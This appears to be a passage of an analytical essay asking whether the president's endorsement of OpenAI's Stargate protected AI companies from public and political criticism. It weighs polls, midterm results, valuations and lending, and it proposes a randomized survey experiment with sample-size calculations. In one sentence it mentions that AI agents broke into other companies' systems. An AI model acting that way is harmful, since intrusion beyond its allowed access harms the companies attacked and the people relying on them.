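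The absence of such a law is weak evidence that the endorsement protected the companies. Congress fails to pass most bills, and it didn't pass a law of this kind under Biden either, when there was no Stargate and the White House took the risks more seriously. Trump opposes strict regulation and could veto a bill, but he would do so because of his views on regulation, which he could hold even if he had never met Altman.

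A simpler reason for the delay is that voters aren't demanding action. In the poll Jain describes, just 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought AI could wipe out humanity but still ranked other issues higher. A senator who ignores their concerns about AI probably won't lose their votes.

### What the midterm elections can tell us

Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on September 29, found that 71% of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. Five weeks later, Democrats won back Congress. Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned on pausing data center permits, won the Texas governorship. These results give critics of the industry some reason for encouragement.

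They shouldn't claim the election as a verdict on AI, however. Republicans were in trouble anyway. Democrats led 51% to 39% in the same Quinnipiac poll, and AP-NORC found that only 26% of Americans thought the country was heading in the right direction. It isn't clear that AI helped the Democrats. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more on the subject. In AP-NORC's poll later that month, the parties were effectively tied, with 23% trusting the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

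Data centers probably mattered more than AI safety because they affect people's electricity bills. The Associated Press found them prominent in several major races. A candidate for governor can promise to stop a data center but can't promise to make a model honest. The next governor of Texas could pause every data center permit in the state, and OpenAI might still not change any of its safety tests.

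### What investors have done

Investors have responded far more favorably than voters. OpenAI was valued at $157 billion in its October 2024 funding round, before Stargate launched. In March 2025, two months after the launch, it agreed to a round of up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. By October 2025, employees were selling shares at a valuation of $500 billion.

OpenAI's valuation roughly tripled in the year around the Stargate launch, but it had been growing about as fast before, so the growth rate doesn't show any clear effect of the launch. Investors valued the company at about $29 billion in April 2023 and $157 billion 18 months later, which is also roughly a tripling each year. SoftBank's investment is weak evidence of what an outsider learned from the president's praise, because SoftBank was also a partner in Stargate.

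Anthropic is a useful comparison because the government turned against it. It was worth $380 billion in February 2026, two weeks before Trump banned its products from federal agencies. By September it was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion, more than five times as much. It might not get that valuation, but investors were at least willing to discuss it. They seem to care much more about sales than about official approval.

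Lenders have been more cautious. They wanted Nvidia's guarantee before they would rely on OpenAI's lease in Ohio, and in November Radar Digital reported that OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its capacity plans for 2027. If OpenAI does cut those plans, the cost of the chips and doubts about how much computing power it can pay for are more likely causes than criticism. A safety warning would not affect lenders' decisions much unless it hurt OpenAI's revenue or led to new regulation.

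### Why the effect is hard to separate

All of this evidence compares the period after the endorsement with the period before it, and much else changed between the two. AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Electricity became more expensive in many places, and people blamed data centers. Models became good enough to threaten more jobs. Each of these would have made the public less friendly to AI companies, and together they could easily hide a modest benefit from the president's support.

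Suppose, as an invented example, that the share of people who think AI is moving too fast rose from 50% to 64% over 2025 and 2026. If the bad news of those years would have raised it to 70% without the endorsement, then the endorsement protected the companies from almost a third of the damage, though a pollster would see only the 14-point rise and conclude that it had failed. It is just as possible that the news alone would have raised the share only to 60%, and that the tie to Trump added the other four points.

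Most polls also ask about AI in general, but the government endorsed particular companies. Someone might think AI is moving too fast and still trust OpenAI most with it. A monthly poll of how much people trust OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by name would have been much more useful, particularly if it had started before January 2025.

### A test that would answer the question

A fairly simple experiment could do better. Researchers would randomly assign a large group of people to read one of two short news stories about Stargate, both describing the same sites and the same $500 billion. In one, Trump announces the venture at the White House, and in the other, Altman announces it at OpenAI's offices. Both groups would then read the same criticism, such as a former employee's account of OpenAI releasing a model before its safety tests were finished, and say whether they believed it and whether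 the government should do something about it.

The president would be the only difference between the groups, so he would account for any difference in their answers. Both groups would need to read about Stargate, because if only one did, the researchers couldn't tell whether people were reacting to Trump or to the money and jobs.

The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to find. Assume that half of those who read the version without Trump believe the criticism. The usual standards are a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a difference of 5 percentage points, the calculation is:

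n ≈ 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people per group

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. Two groups of 1,570 make 3,140 people, about the size of the larger polls described above. Detecting an effect of 2 points would take about 9,800 people per group.

An average over everyone could be misleading, though, because Trump's name probably pushes people in opposite directions. With invented results, it might look like this:

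| Share who believe the criticism | Altman announces Stargate | Trump announces Stargate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 50% | 42% | −8 points |
| Democrats | 50% | 58% | +8 points |
| Equal numbers of both | 50% | 50% | None |

The endorsement would have protected OpenAI among the voters that Republican senators listen to and made criticism more partisan, but a researcher who looked only at the bottom row would report that it did nothing. The study therefore needs 1,570 people from each party in each group, or about 6,300 in all.

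The experiment could also go wrong if Trump's name simply makes people like or dislike OpenAI, regardless of what they read next. To find out whether the endorsement weakens criticism in particular, half of each group would have to read no criticism. That makes four groups, and the comparison includes the random error of all four. Detecting a 5-point difference in how much the criticism changes people's minds would take about 3,140 people per group, or 12,560 in total, before splitting them by party.

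Even this experiment would measure only the effect of one news story over a few minutes. Most Americans already know that Trump supports the AI industry, so most people shown the version with Altman alone would already know about the endorsement, and the experiment could underestimate its effect.

The one-dollar deals need a different test, because any protection they gave the companies would come from civil servants getting used to the products. Agencies began using ChatGPT and Claude at different times, so surveys of civil servants' trust in OpenAI and Anthropic, repeated every few months, could have shown whether trust rose soon after an agency's staff got the product, compared with agencies still waiting. It is too late to survey the first year of the deals, but state and local governments are only now getting access to the new discounts, so a researcher who started soon could still run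 the surveys there.
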